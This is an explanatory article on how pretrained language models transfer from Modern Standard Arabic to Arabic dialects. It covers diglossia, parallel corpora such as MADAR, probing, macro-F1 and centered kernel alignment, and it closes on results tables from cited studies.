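# Transfer from a standard language to its dialects in pretrained language models

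## Standard languages, dialects and the expectation that models carry over

Language models learn mostly from text that people write formally, such as news sites, encyclopedias, books and government pages, so most of their training data is in the standard form of its language. Many of their users speak, and increasingly write, other varieties, such as Egyptian Arabic, Swiss German or Cantonese. Developers have mostly expected a model that handles the standard form to handle related varieties too. Standard-to-dialect transfer is the performance on a dialect that comes from training on the standard. Researchers study how much transfer occurs and how much it varies across dialects.

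### Standard varieties, dialects and diglossia

Linguists use "variety" as a neutral word for any form of a language. Schools teach the standard variety, newspapers print it, and grammars and dictionaries fix its rules and spelling. A dialect is a regional or social variety without an official written norm. The distinction reflects institutional support rather than worth, since dialects follow rules of their own. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language*, a survey by Joshi, Dabre and colleagues (2024), uses "dialect" more broadly to include national varieties such as Australian English, which has its own dictionaries. The narrower sense suits Arabic better, because much of the difficulty models have with its dialects starts with the lack of a spelling norm.

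In some communities everybody uses two varieties of a language, each for its own purposes. The linguist Charles Ferguson gave this situation its English name in *Diglossia* (1959), with Arabic, Modern Greek, Swiss German and Haitian Creole as his defining cases. People use the standard for sermons, university lectures, news broadcasts and newspaper editorials, and the dialect for talking with family, instructing waiters and performing radio soap operas. Children pick up the dialect at home and learn the standard at school, and no part of the community uses the standard for ordinary conversation. This lack of everyday use distinguishes diglossia from the more common situation in which the standard resembles the everyday speech of some region or class, as standard Persian resembles the speech of Tehran.

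Ferguson listed the personal letter among the uses of the standard, but this has changed. *The MADAR Arabic Dialect Corpus and Lexicon* (Bouamor, Habash and colleagues, 2018) describes dialect as the emerging primary written language of informal communication online in the Arab world, in chats, blogs, emails and forums. Models now process written dialect, which hardly existed for most of the history of diglossia.

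A dialect continuum is a chain of varieties in which speakers of neighbouring varieties understand each other but speakers from the two ends may not. Arabic is both diglossic and a continuum. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is used in education, media and official life from Morocco to Oman but is nobody's mother tongue. The dialects form the continuum, and linguists usually divide them into regional groups such as Maghrebi (North African), Egyptian, Levantine and Gulf.

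Bouamor and colleagues estimated how much vocabulary the dialects along this chain share with each other and with MSA. They had native speakers translate 2,000 short sentences from a travel phrasebook into the dialects of 25 cities, working from English or French so that MSA wording would not influence the translations. The dialects of Amman and Jerusalem shared 54.4% of their vocabulary, while those of Sfax in Tunisia and Alexandria in Egypt shared only about 13%. Muscat, in Oman, had the dialect with the most vocabulary in common with MSA, at 37.5%, and Sfax had the one with the least, at about 12%.

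These figures look low given Ferguson's remark that a standard language and its dialect share the bulk of their vocabulary. This is probably partly because he counted a word as shared even when its form varied. The translators had no spelling guidelines, so the same word could easily appear in two written forms. Phrasebook sentences also use many everyday words, and Ferguson observed that everyday concepts often have one word in the standard and another in the dialect. For example, "see" is *ra'a* in standard Arabic and *shaf* in conversation, and a newspaper that quotes someone who said *shaf* will print *ra'a*.

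The relation between dialect and standard differs across German-speaking countries. In Switzerland, dialect has high prestige and people largely reserve Standard German for writing, a situation called diglossia. In Germany and Austria, according to *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024), regiolects, intermediate forms closer to the standard, have partly replaced the traditional dialects. In the paper's survey of 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages, 66% said they write their dialect at least occasionally, and 65% opposed a standard spelling for it. The respondents were self-selected and included many language activists, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that many speakers want their dialect to remain without a standard spelling.

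Unlike Standard Arabic, written standard Chinese is close to the everyday speech of hundreds of millions of people, because it follows Mandarin. Cantonese speakers, however, learn at school to write words they would not say. Ferguson thought the label "separate languages" suited the regional varieties of Chinese even better than the Arabic dialects.

### One question in five varieties

*When Alignment Hurts* (Elshabrawy, Kaing and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the differences with a sentence from the same phrasebook collection, "How much does the breakfast cost?", in MSA and four regional dialects. The transliteration below is simplified.

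| Variety | Sentence | "How much" | Word for cost | "Breakfast" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSA | kam taklifat al-iftar? | kam | taklifat | al-iftar |
| Egyptian | bkam al-fitar? | bkam | none | al-fitar |
| Levantine | addi haq al-tarwiqa? | addi | haq | al-tarwiqa |
| Gulf | bkam al-riyooq? | bkam | none | al-riyooq |
| Maghrebi | bqaddash futoor al-sabaah? | bqaddash | none | futoor al-sabaah |

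Only the article *al-*, "the", appears in all five sentences. MSA, Egyptian and Gulf all use *kam*, though the two dialects attach a preposition to it ("for how much"). The words for breakfast in MSA, Egyptian and Maghrebi are built on the same three consonants, f-t-r, and the Maghrebi phrase adds "of the morning". The Levantine and Gulf words for breakfast, *tarwiqa* and *riyooq*, resemble nothing in the MSA sentence. Only MSA and Levantine include a separate word for the cost, and the two words are different.

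Related words in different dialects can look unrelated. Levantine *addi* and Maghrebi *qaddash* are an example, but Levantine speakers commonly pronounce the old *q* as a glottal stop, and restoring it makes the two words begin alike. Words that look alike can also differ in meaning or spelling. Levantine *haq*, here "price", exists in MSA, where it usually means "right" or "truth". Egyptian and Gulf *bkam* are identical in transliteration, but only the Egyptian spelling has a letter for the long vowel.

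A program that compared whole written words would find no match between the MSA question and any of the other four. Someone who reads MSA would probably guess the meaning of the Egyptian version at once but struggle with the Levantine one.

This one sentence is not necessarily typical. The Riyadh version of another sentence in the collection, "This room is too small", is *al-ghurfa saghira jiddan*, which is the MSA sentence without the word for "this". The Sfax version uses *al-bayt* for "the room", a word that means "the house" in MSA.

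### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot transfer

Developers train a modern language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts hidden or upcoming words in billions of words of ordinary text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly after each error. This text needs no labels because the original words are the correct answers. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on examples of a particular task, such as product reviews that people have marked as positive or negative.

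Two kinds of model matter for dialects. An encoder model, such as Google's BERT and its many Arabic descendants, takes in a whole sentence at once and turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word's use in that sentence. A small classifier then converts the vectors into labels, such as noun or verb, person or place, and pleased or angry. A generative model, the kind used in chatbots, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words before it. An encoder can be tested only on what it recognises in dialect text, while a generative model can also be tested on writing the dialect.

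Zero-shot transfer means training a model on a task in one variety and testing it in another, with no labelled examples from the second. For example, a researcher might fine-tune an encoder on book reviews in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and test it on Egyptian ones. The pretraining text may well have contained some Egyptian, since "zero" refers only to labelled examples. In work on generative models, "zero-shot" can also describe a prompt with no worked examples, as when Elshabrawy and colleagues ask models to rewrite an MSA sentence in the dialect of a given city.

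### Why transfer should work, and why it may not

Transfer can be expected because a pretrained model builds its representation of a word from all the contexts in which the word appeared. When a Riyadh speaker writes *saghira*, "small", with the standard spelling, the model can draw on what it learned about the word from MSA. It can also draw on what it learned about MSA grammar. Bouamor and colleagues, summarising earlier linguistic work, report that Arabic dialects differ from one another less in syntax than in word forms. The word for "not" changes from place to place, for example, but mostly keeps the same position in the sentence. The standard and the dialects also share a script, apart from the Latin-letter spelling that some people use in chats. Even when a word such as *tarwiqa* is unknown to the model, the known words around it narrow down what it can mean.

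A model trained on the standard language can still fail on a dialect sentence for several reasons, the most obvious being unfamiliar vocabulary. *A Panoramic Survey of Natural Language Processing in the Arab World* (2020) gives the example of "car", which is *sayyara* in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), *arabiyya* in Egyptian and *motar* in Gulf Arabic. Word forms also differ. "I will write" is roughly *sa-aktub* in MSA but *bash niktib* in Tunisian, and the prefix *n-* that marks "I" in Tunisian marks "we" in MSA.

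The lack of a standard spelling adds to the problem. Some people spell a dialect word as it sounds and others spell it like the related standard word, so the evidence about a single word is split among several spellings. Models break rare words into smaller pieces, which reduces the difficulty but does not remove it.

Words that look the same but mean something else are harder to notice. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (2025) reports that some written forms have different meanings in different varieties of Arabic. For example, Egyptian *arabiyya*, "car", is spelled the same as the standard adjective for "Arabic". In these cases knowledge of MSA does harm because it supports the wrong reading. How much harm depends on the task. A model that reads the Sfax phrase for "small room" as "small house" has still identified the noun and adjective correctly.

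Dialect text is also scarce in pretraining collections. People write plenty of it, but much of it is in private messages, and collectors have to separate dialect text from MSA and sort it by region. Elshabrawy and colleagues describe MSA as dominating the resources while dozens of dialects remain underrepresented.

Early assessments of transfer were negative. Bouamor and colleagues called it impractical to apply tools made for Modern Standard Arabic directly to dialects, and *A Panoramic Survey of Natural Language Processing in the Arab World* judged the results quite poor. Both assessments mainly concerned earlier software, such as grammatical analysers built for one variety. Pretrained models learn from far more text, much of it a mix of varieties, so transfer had to be reassessed.

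### The dialect gap and uneven transfer

The dialect gap is the difference between a model's score on the standard variety of a language and its score on a dialect. Joshi and colleagues collect examples from several languages. Machine translation to and from English is worse for dialects of Portuguese and Bengali than for the standard varieties, and popular models do worse on a standard set of English comprehension tasks when the text is in African-American English. The gap can also reflect other differences between the two tests. If the Modern Standard Arabic test consists of news reports and the dialect test consists of tweets, for example, the gap mixes the effects of dialect and genre. This is one reason researchers value collections that contain the same sentences in every variety.

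Measuring transfer from a standard language to a dialect requires a comparison with a model pretrained without the standard. The gap between one model's scores on the standard and on the dialect does not show how much the standard contributed. In an invented example, a model pretrained on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and some dialect text scores 90 on MSA, 80 on dialect A and 60 on dialect B, so the gaps are 10 and 30 points. A model pretrained on the same dialect text without the MSA scores 50 on A and 55 on B. MSA therefore contributed 30 points to A and 5 to B.

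This pattern, in which training on the standard language helps some dialects much more than others, is called disproportionate transfer. It is easy to miss because the average gain over the two dialects is 17.5 points. A developer who saw only that average would conclude that MSA training serves Arabic speakers well, although it does very little for speakers of B.

In *From FusHa to Folk*, Khalak, Issam and Spanakis (2026) find that Arabic encoder models transfer from standard Arabic to its dialects, but some dialects benefit more than others.

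## How transfer to a dialect is measured

Khalak and colleagues base this finding on scores on language tasks and on a comparison of the vectors that different models compute for the same sentences. The zero-shot score gap is a simpler measurement, but it is not enough on its own.

### The zero-shot score gap

The zero-shot score gap is the dialect gap of a system trained on labelled text in the standard variety only. Parallel sentences keep differences of genre out of the comparison. For Arabic, they can come from the MADAR corpus, a phrasebook collection whose sentences average 6.5 words. It has 2,000 sentences in 25 city dialects and another 10,000 in the dialects of Doha, Beirut, Cairo, Tunis and Rabat. Bouamor and colleagues avoided an Arabic source text because an earlier collection had started from Egyptian sentences, and every dialect in it came out looking close to Egyptian. They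 also told the translators not to mix varieties, so the sentences are tidier than what people post online.

Abo Mokh, Adel and colleagues (2026), in *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank*, added grammatical analyses to 1,000 of these sentences in each of the five cities' dialects, to match an existing set in MSA. An analysis links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation, such as subject or object. A parser is a program that predicts these analyses, and its score here is the percentage of words with both the correct link and the correct relation. The team trained one parser on 700 MSA sentences and one on the same 700 sentences in each dialect, then tested them on 150 other sentences per variety.

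| Test variety | Parser trained on MSA | Parser trained on the test variety | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSA | 83.2 | 83.2 | 0 |
| Doha | 70.8 | 85.4 | 14.6 |
| Tunis | 67.9 | 83.4 | 15.5 |
| Cairo | 67.2 | 82.0 | 14.8 |
| Rabat | 66.6 | 83.9 | 17.3 |
| Beirut | 64.6 | 81.1 | 16.5 |

The MSA parser scores 12.4 points lower on Doha than on MSA and 18.6 points lower on Beirut, the largest zero-shot gap among the dialects. But the Beirut sentences seem to be hard in themselves, since even the parser trained on Beirut reaches only 81.1. Compared with parsers trained on each dialect, the MSA parser does worst on Rabat. With 150 test sentences per variety, differences of about a point could easily be due to chance.

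All the parsers use vectors from CAMeLBERT-Mix, an encoder pretrained on both MSA and dialects, so this gap reflects differences in labeled training data, not in pretraining. The test is also easier than parsing real dialect text, because its sentences use a conventional spelling that linguists devised for the dialects and their words are already correctly split into parts.

### Probes

A probe tests what a pretrained model's vectors already contain. An encoder processes text through a stack of layers, usually twelve, and produces a new vector for every word at each layer. The researcher freezes the model, runs labelled sentences through it, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. Khalak and colleagues use the simplest common form:

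y = softmax(Wz + b)

z is the vector from one layer, W is a table of weights with one row for each possible label, and b holds one constant per label, so Wz + b gives one score per label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if a probe gives a word scores of 2 for noun, 1 for verb and 0 for adjective, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the probe predicts "noun". Training adjusts only W and b. If such a simple classifier does well, the vectors must already have contained the information in a form that is easy to extract.

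For tasks that label single words, Khalak and colleagues use the vector of a word's last piece if the model has split the word. For tasks that label whole sentences, they average the vectors of all the pieces in the sentence. They train the probe on 80% of the examples and test it on the other 20%. Both parts come from the same variety, so when they probe an MSA model on Egyptian text, they train the probe on Egyptian labels. This measures only transfer from the model's pretraining, whereas the parsing experiment measured transfer from labels.

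A probe can also learn the task by itself, with little help from the vectors. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes checking for this with a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and the same probe is trained to predict it. The model's vectors don't reflect these labels, so a high score means that the probe is memorising. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. In that paper, linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as probes with extra layers and were more selective. Khalak and colleagues chose a linear probe, which helps, but they describe no control task.

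### Macro-F1

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor measure when one label is much more common than the others. If a test has 900 positive comments and 100 negative ones, a classifier that always answers "positive" is 90% accurate but never identifies a negative comment.

The F1 score reveals this. For each label, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The always-positive classifier has an F1 of 0.95 on positive comments and 0 on negative ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

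Opitz and Burst show in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) that researchers also use a second formula under the same name. This formula averages precision and recall over the labels before combining them, and the two results can differ by as much as 0.5. In the same invented example, a classifier that recognises 90 of the 900 positive comments and 90 of the 100 negative ones has an F1 of 0.18 for each label. Its macro-F1 is 0.18 by the usual formula and 0.50 by the second. Khalak and colleagues report macro-F1 without its formula, but they probably used the usual one, which common software computes.

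### The models and tests in the Arabic comparison

Khalak and colleagues compare 13 encoders, all of the BERT type so that differences in architecture do not affect the comparison. Three are general models from the CAMeLBERT family: one pretrained on MSA, one on many dialects, and one on MSA, dialects and Classical Arabic together. The other ten are dialect-specific. SaudiBERT, EgyBERT, DarijaBERT (Moroccan) and DziriBERT (Algerian) come from separate projects. The other six are AraRoBERTa models for Saudi, Egyptian, Omani, Lebanese, Jordanian and Algerian, most of them pretrained on very little text.

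The team tests each model on part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations) and sentiment analysis. They probe every layer separately and report the best layer's result, because models store different information in different layers. They test all models on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), and also compare each dialect-specific model with the three general ones on its own dialect.

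No single collection covers these tasks in all the dialects, so the tests come from many sources. The table gives the number of examples for each variety before the team equalised sample sizes.

| Variety | Parts of speech | Named entities | Sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSA | 2,399 | 3,050 | 21,696 |
| Saudi | 1,774 | 2,000 | 10,146 |
| Omani | 1,633 | 2,000 | 2,906 |
| Jordanian | 159 | 570 | 30,603 |
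| Lebanese | 240 | 190 | 1,142 |
| Egyptian | 338 | 210 | 24,546 |
| Algerian | 731 | 1,153 | 7,828 |
| Moroccan | 145 | 2,177 | 6,306 |

The Moroccan part-of-speech test set is a fifth of the data, or 29 sentences. With so few sentences, picking the best layer after seeing the test scores favours layers that scored well by chance, and the paper describes no separate data for choosing the layer.

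### The relative difference between two models

To compare a general model with a dialect-specific one, Khalak and colleagues compute

Δ = (F1 of the dialect-specific model − F1 of the general model) / F1 of the dialect-specific model

For example, if the dialect-specific model scores 0.80 and the general model 0.72, delta is (0.80 − 0.72) / 0.80 = 0.10, so the general model falls 10% short. A negative delta means the general model did better. Dividing by the dialect-specific score is meant to make deltas comparable across dialects whose tests differ in difficulty. Scores of 0.40 and 0.32 also differ by 0.08, but they give a delta of 0.20.

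Delta depends as much on the dialect-specific model as on the transfer. The study includes two such models for Egyptian: EgyBERT, pretrained on about a billion words and word pieces, and AraRoBERTa's Egyptian model, pretrained on 37 million. The same general model, tested on the same Egyptian sentences, therefore has two values of delta, and it will usually seem to do better when compared with the weaker Egyptian model. A negative delta can mean that MSA transfers well or that nobody has built a good model for the dialect. Khalak and colleagues find that the sign of delta varies with the task and the amount of pretraining text.

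Dividing by a score also does not make different tests equivalent. The MSA sentiment test consists of book reviews and the Egyptian one of tweets. For Lebanese and Jordanian, the "sentiment" data come from collections of hate speech and abusive language, a different problem. The Algerian part-of-speech sentences come from a treebank that Abo Mokh and colleagues describe as romanized, with French mixed in, and Khalak and colleagues do not mention converting them to Arabic script. A high delta for Algerian could therefore partly reflect the script. Comparing models within one dialect and task is reasonably safe, but ranking dialects by delta is much less so.

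Khalak and colleagues knew of no public entity-labelled data for Gulf dialects, so they took the 2,000 MADAR sentences for Riyadh and the 2,000 for Muscat and labelled them automatically, using a version of the multi-dialect CAMeLBERT that its developers had fine-tuned to recognise entities. The labels therefore include that model's mistakes, which a probe on CAMeLBERT's vectors can probably reproduce more easily than a probe on SaudiBERT's. The team warns of noise in the labels, but a bias towards CAMeLBERT would be worse than noise, because it would lower delta for Saudi and Omani in particular and make transfer to the Gulf look better than it is.

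### Deciding which dialect a sentence belongs to

Much of the test data came from social media, where any collection of "Jordanian" posts will include some in other varieties. Khalak and colleagues ran every sentence through a dialect classifier that predicts a city, mapped each city to its country, and kept only the sentences whose predicted country matched their label. This filtering may be the main reason only 7,828 of the 49,942 examples in the Algerian sentiment collection remained.

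The method assumes that each sentence belongs to one dialect. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* tests that assumption on 978 dialect tweets from 14 countries. Three annotators from each of 11 countries judged whether a speaker from their country could have written each tweet, and the majority judgment counted. When the countries were grouped into five regions, 56% of the tweets were acceptable in more than one region and 12% in all five. The Maghreb shared the fewest tweets with other regions, while only 11 tweets were acceptable in Yemen alone.

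Longer test sentences would not solve the problem, because a tweet's length correlated only weakly (−0.28) with the number of countries where it was acceptable. Tweets that annotators rated as further from MSA also tended to be acceptable in fewer countries, and this correlation was stronger (−0.52).

A filter that accepts only sentences specific to one country therefore discards many valid Algerian or Jordanian sentences. The sentences it keeps probably have the most local vocabulary, which should make them harder for an MSA model than ordinary dialect writing. If so, the scores understate how well MSA models handle everyday dialect text. The effect would also differ by region, since Levantine and Gulf sentences are more often ambiguous as to country than Maghrebi ones.

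### Centered kernel alignment

Unlike the measurements described so far, centered kernel alignment (CKA) needs no labelled tests, only sentences, and compares how two models represent them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. We can't compare two models' vectors number by number, because the fifth number in one model has no connection with the fifth in the other. CKA instead measures how similar each pair of sentences is within each model, then checks whether the two patterns agree.

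In practice, a researcher runs the same sentences through both models and averages the word vectors of each sentence at a given layer. The table X has one row per sentence and one column per number in the first model's vectors, and Y is the same for the second model. After subtracting each column's mean from that column, the researcher computes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of XᵀY comes from multiplying a column of X by a column of Y sentence by sentence and adding up the products. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1 and does not change if one model's vectors are all rotated together or all multiplied by the same number.

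In an invented example, one model represents three sentences by the single values 4, 5 and 6, and another represents them by 2, 2 and 5. Subtracting each model's mean gives (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 2). The products of these centred values sum to 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The squares of the centred values sum to 2 for the first model and 6 for the second, so CKA is 3² / (2 × 6) = 0.75. Both models separate the third sentence from the first, but the second sentence lies halfway between them in the first model and coincides with the first sentence in the other.

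Khalak and colleagues used CKA to compare the MSA model with each dialect-specific model layer by layer on the 2,000 parallel MADAR sentences per city, and averaged the results across each country's cities. They ran the comparison with both models processing the dialect sentences, with both processing the MSA versions, and with each processing its own variety.

The similarity between the MSA model and the dialect models was always below 0.8, and was lowest when each model processed its own variety. SaudiBERT was the closest to the MSA model in all three comparisons, followed by DziriBERT, EgyBERT and DarijaBERT. The AraRoBERTa models scored lower, which Khalak and colleagues attribute partly to their small pretraining collections. The team concludes from the values below 0.8 that MSA models and dialect models each miss nuances of the other's variety.

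That conclusion needs a baseline, which the study lacks. Two models built by different teams, with different vocabularies and training text, would not reach 1 even if both had learned only MSA. Comparing two independent MSA models would show how much of the shortfall is due to dialect.

The lower end of the scale is not fixed either. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows that ordinary CKA is above zero even for unrelated random data, and that this chance level rises as the vectors get longer and the examples fewer. When both models have vectors of length P, it is approximately P / (P + N + 1) for N examples. With 2,000 sentences and vectors of 768 numbers, the usual BERT size, that is 768 / 2,769, or about 0.28. Real vectors vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance level is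 probably lower. A researcher can estimate it by shuffling the order of the sentences for one model and computing CKA again, or avoid the problem with a corrected version of CKA. Either step would make values such as 0.5 easier to interpret, though it probably wouldn't change the ranking of the models much.

### Similar vectors and useful vectors

Two models with a high CKA may not perform equally well on a task. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared three image-recognition networks: one trained normally, one trained on random labels so that it could only memorise, and one untrained. The early layers of all three had fairly high CKA with one another, yet they detected very different features, which were not equally useful when tested with probes.

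CKA can also be low between sets of vectors that work equally well. Davari and colleagues shifted the vectors of some of 10,000 images in a direction that did not affect the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted sets fell to almost zero, although the same linear classifier still sorted over 90% of the images correctly in both. They also trained a network whose chart of CKA values between layers looked like a Christmas tree, with a loss of less than half a percentage point of accuracy. They do not reject CKA, but they advise particular caution with publicly available pretrained models, whose training the researcher did not control. All the models in the Arabic comparison are publicly available pretrained models.

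For language models, the evidence on CKA is somewhat better. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) checked similarity measures against differences in probing accuracy between BERT models and layers. CKA followed those differences more closely than one of the main alternatives. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, found no measure consistently best.

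DziriBERT is the clearest example of the problem in Arabic. Of the ten dialect-specific models, it is the second closest to the MSA model by CKA, ahead of EgyBERT. On MSA text, however, probes on its vectors do poorly in all three tasks, while probes on EgyBERT's vectors are among the best of the group. Khalak and colleagues cite Davari's work to explain the mismatch. The phrasebook sentences may also contribute. Differences in length, or between questions and statements, could dominate the vectors of almost any encoder, so two models' vectors could be similar in those respects but differ in how they represent the grammar and vocabulary that the tasks require.

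CKA does not measure the dialect either, because the two Saudi models rank differently when each model processes its own variety. SaudiBERT ranks first, while AraRoBERTa's Saudi model ranks below the Jordanian, Lebanese, Algerian and Egyptian AraRoBERTa models.

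## Which abilities carry over: grammar, names and sentiment

CKA compares two models' vectors as a whole, but on a dialect sentence the same vectors can be good enough for one task and too poor for another. For example, the invented Egyptian sentence *mabahibbish il-arabiyya* means "I don't like the car". Egyptian expresses "not" with *ma-* before the verb and *-sh* after it, while MSA puts a separate word before the verb, as in *la uhibbu as-sayyara*.

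A part-of-speech tagger has to label the first word as a verb and the second as a noun. Word order and the article help, even if the words are unfamiliar. The tagger is most likely to mislabel *arabiyya*, because Egyptians spell it like the standard adjective for "Arabic". An entity recogniser has to find no names in the sentence. A sentiment classifier has to detect the negation, and if it misses the *-sh* it will probably label the sentence positive. Because the whole sentence gets one label, that mistake makes the entire answer wrong, while a tagger that mislabels *arabiyya* still gets credit for the verb.

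By this reasoning, word classes should carry over best and sentiment worst. The Arabic evidence partly agrees, and the Cantonese evidence mostly doesn't.

### Probes on Arabic dialects

Khalak and colleagues find that the MSA model is competitive with dialect-specific models on part-of-speech tagging and named entities for several dialects, but weaker on sentiment for most of them. Even the multi-dialect CAMeLBERT often beats it on sentiment, despite having less than half as much pretraining text (5.8 billion against 12.6 billion words and word pieces). The MSA model is not weak at sentiment in general, since it beats every other model on MSA book reviews.

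The paper charts the per-dialect results as relative differences and describes patterns without listing the scores in the text. Egyptian and Algerian are the clearest exceptions to the overall pattern, because EgyBERT and DziriBERT do especially well on part-of-speech tagging as well as on sentiment. Khalak and colleagues connect this to word structure. Arabic attaches small words such as "and" to the next word, so their tagger has to predict combined labels, such as "conjunction + noun" for the single written word meaning "and mobile". Dialects differ from MSA in what they attach and how, so tagging is partly a test of dialect word forms. The romanized test sentences may also have contributed to the Algerian result.

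The evidence on names is the least settled. Khalak and colleagues report in their results that the mixed CAMeLBERT, pretrained on MSA, dialects and Classical Arabic, does worse than dialect-specific models on entities in strongly dialectal text, but in their discussion they credit it with an advantage on entities. Both could be true for different dialects. A CAMeLBERT model also produced the Saudi and Omani entity labels, which probably favours the CAMeLBERT family.

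### Testing the explanation

Khalak and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the similar syntax of MSA and the dialects, which helps with part-of-speech tagging. They also note that dialect writers often switch to MSA for names, which helps with named entity recognition. In their account, sentiment transfers less well because it depends on dialect idioms, non-standard spelling and negation patterns that MSA pretraining text lacks.

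The experiments measured the scores but did not test this explanation for them. The team did not count how many names in the dialect texts take their MSA form, or check whether the misclassified comments contained dialect negation or idioms. Other studies provide relevant evidence on each part of the explanation.

Good part-of-speech tagging scores are weak evidence that syntax carries over. Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues describe the CAMeLBERT models in *The Interplay of Variant, Size, and Task Type* (2021). They pretrained one model each on MSA, dialects and Classical Arabic with the same settings, then fine-tuned all three on the same labelled data. On Egyptian tagging, the MSA model scored 93.6%, the multi-dialect model 92.7% and the Classical Arabic model 92.3%. On Gulf Arabic, the three were within 0.2 points of one another. Since the Classical Arabic model tagged modern Egyptian almost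 as well as the others, the task is a poor measure of what a model learned in pretraining. The models probably learned most of what they needed from the labelled Egyptian training data, about 134,000 words. The probes in the newer study leave the model frozen, so labels can make up for less of what pretraining missed, but the probes also learn from labels in the dialect.

Genre could also explain the multi-dialect model's advantage on dialect sentiment. Its pretraining text included phone transcripts, online comments and song lyrics, while the MSA model's was mainly news, Wikipedia and web pages. Much of the dialect sentiment data comes from social media, so the multi-dialect model might win simply because it was pretrained on similar text. But Inoue and colleagues tested sentiment on three collections of tweets in which, by their estimate, 57% to 78% of the sentences were MSA, and the MSA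 model beat the multi-dialect model on all three, by 1.2 to 3.7 points. If experience of informal writing were decisive, the multi-dialect model should have won on these tweets too. The dialect itself is therefore the more likely cause, though these results don't show whether idioms or negation are responsible.

### When the labels are also in MSA

The probes learned from labelled examples in each dialect. Many developers have no such examples and train on MSA labels alone, which is the zero-shot setting. Khalifa, Hassan and Fahmy (2021), in *Zero-Resource Multi-Dialectal Arabic Natural Language Understanding*, measured the resulting loss in performance on three tasks with XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder pretrained on web text in many languages. Their sentence-level task was sarcasm detection. The table gives results for the larger of their two models. Scores are accuracy for parts of speech and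 macro-F1 for the other tasks.

| Task | Tested on MSA | Tested on dialect | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named entities (mixed dialects) | 68.3 | 47.3 | 21.0 |
| Parts of speech, Levantine | 98.2 | 81.2 | 17.0 |
| Parts of speech, Egyptian | 98.2 | 82.3 | 15.9 |
| Parts of speech, Gulf | 98.2 | 85.9 | 12.3 |
| Sarcasm (mixed dialects) | 71.6 | 62.9 | 8.7 |

Here named entity recognition loses the most and sarcasm detection, the sentence-level task, loses the least, which is nearly the reverse of the probing results. Part of the difference comes from the scales. Guessing at random between two labels gives a macro-F1 of roughly 40 to 50, depending on how rare sarcasm is. The sarcasm model loses between a quarter and two fifths of its advantage over guessing. The entity model, whose baseline is close to zero, loses about 31%. The part-of-speech tagger loses under a quarter, even assuming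 a baseline of 25% from labelling every word as a noun. By this measure, tagging loses the smallest share, and names and sarcasm lose about the same share.

The same model tags dialects much more accurately when its training data include dialect tweets, reaching 97.0% for Egyptian, 94.4% for Gulf and 93.2% for Levantine. Most of the zero-shot loss in tagging therefore comes from the lack of labelled dialect examples, and removing it may not require better pretraining.

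The 21-point loss on entities is surprising if dialect writers mostly use MSA forms for names, but it may come from the words around the names. Arabic has no capital letters, and many names are also ordinary words. For example, *karam* is both a man's name and the word for "generosity". In self-training, a model labels unlabelled text and then trains on its most confident labels. Khalifa and colleagues did this with dialect comments from news sites and compared their smaller model's errors before and after. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, including cases where a dialect word looks like an MSA name or like a word that often accompanies names in MSA. Self-training raised the larger model's entity score on dialect by 8.1 points and its sarcasm score by 4.5, but its tagging accuracy by at most 2.5.

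Genre also accounts for much of the difficulty with names. After training on MSA news, the larger model scored 91.4 on entities in other MSA news and 68.3 on MSA tweets. That 23-point drop involves no dialect, and it is slightly larger than the further drop from MSA tweets to dialect tweets. Someone who tested the model only on MSA news and dialect tweets would see a 44-point gap and could easily attribute all of it to dialect.

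### Egyptian, Moroccan and Syrian entities

In *Cross-Dialectal Named Entity Recognition in Arabic*, Elkhbir, Zaratiana and colleagues (2023) trained a named entity recogniser on 500 MSA sentences from news and weblogs. They tested it on 353 Egyptian, 378 Moroccan and 361 Syrian sentences from a collection of translations. For the MSA column, they trained on 350 other MSA sentences and tested on the original 500. They did this with eight pretrained encoders, and the table below gives the F1 scores for five of them.

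| Encoder | Pretraining text | MSA | Syrian | Egyptian | Moroccan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAMeLBERT-MSA | MSA | 78.3 | 67.7 | 59.7 | 54.1 |
| ARBERTv2 | MSA | 78.5 | 68.1 | 59.1 | 54.2 |
| CAMeLBERT-Mix | MSA, dialects, Classical | 77.4 | 63.7 | 57.9 | 52.7 |
| CAMeLBERT-DA | dialects | 70.3 | 58.2 | 54.6 | 44.1 |
| mBERT | 104 languages | 72.7 | 57.1 | 50.5 | 47.9 |

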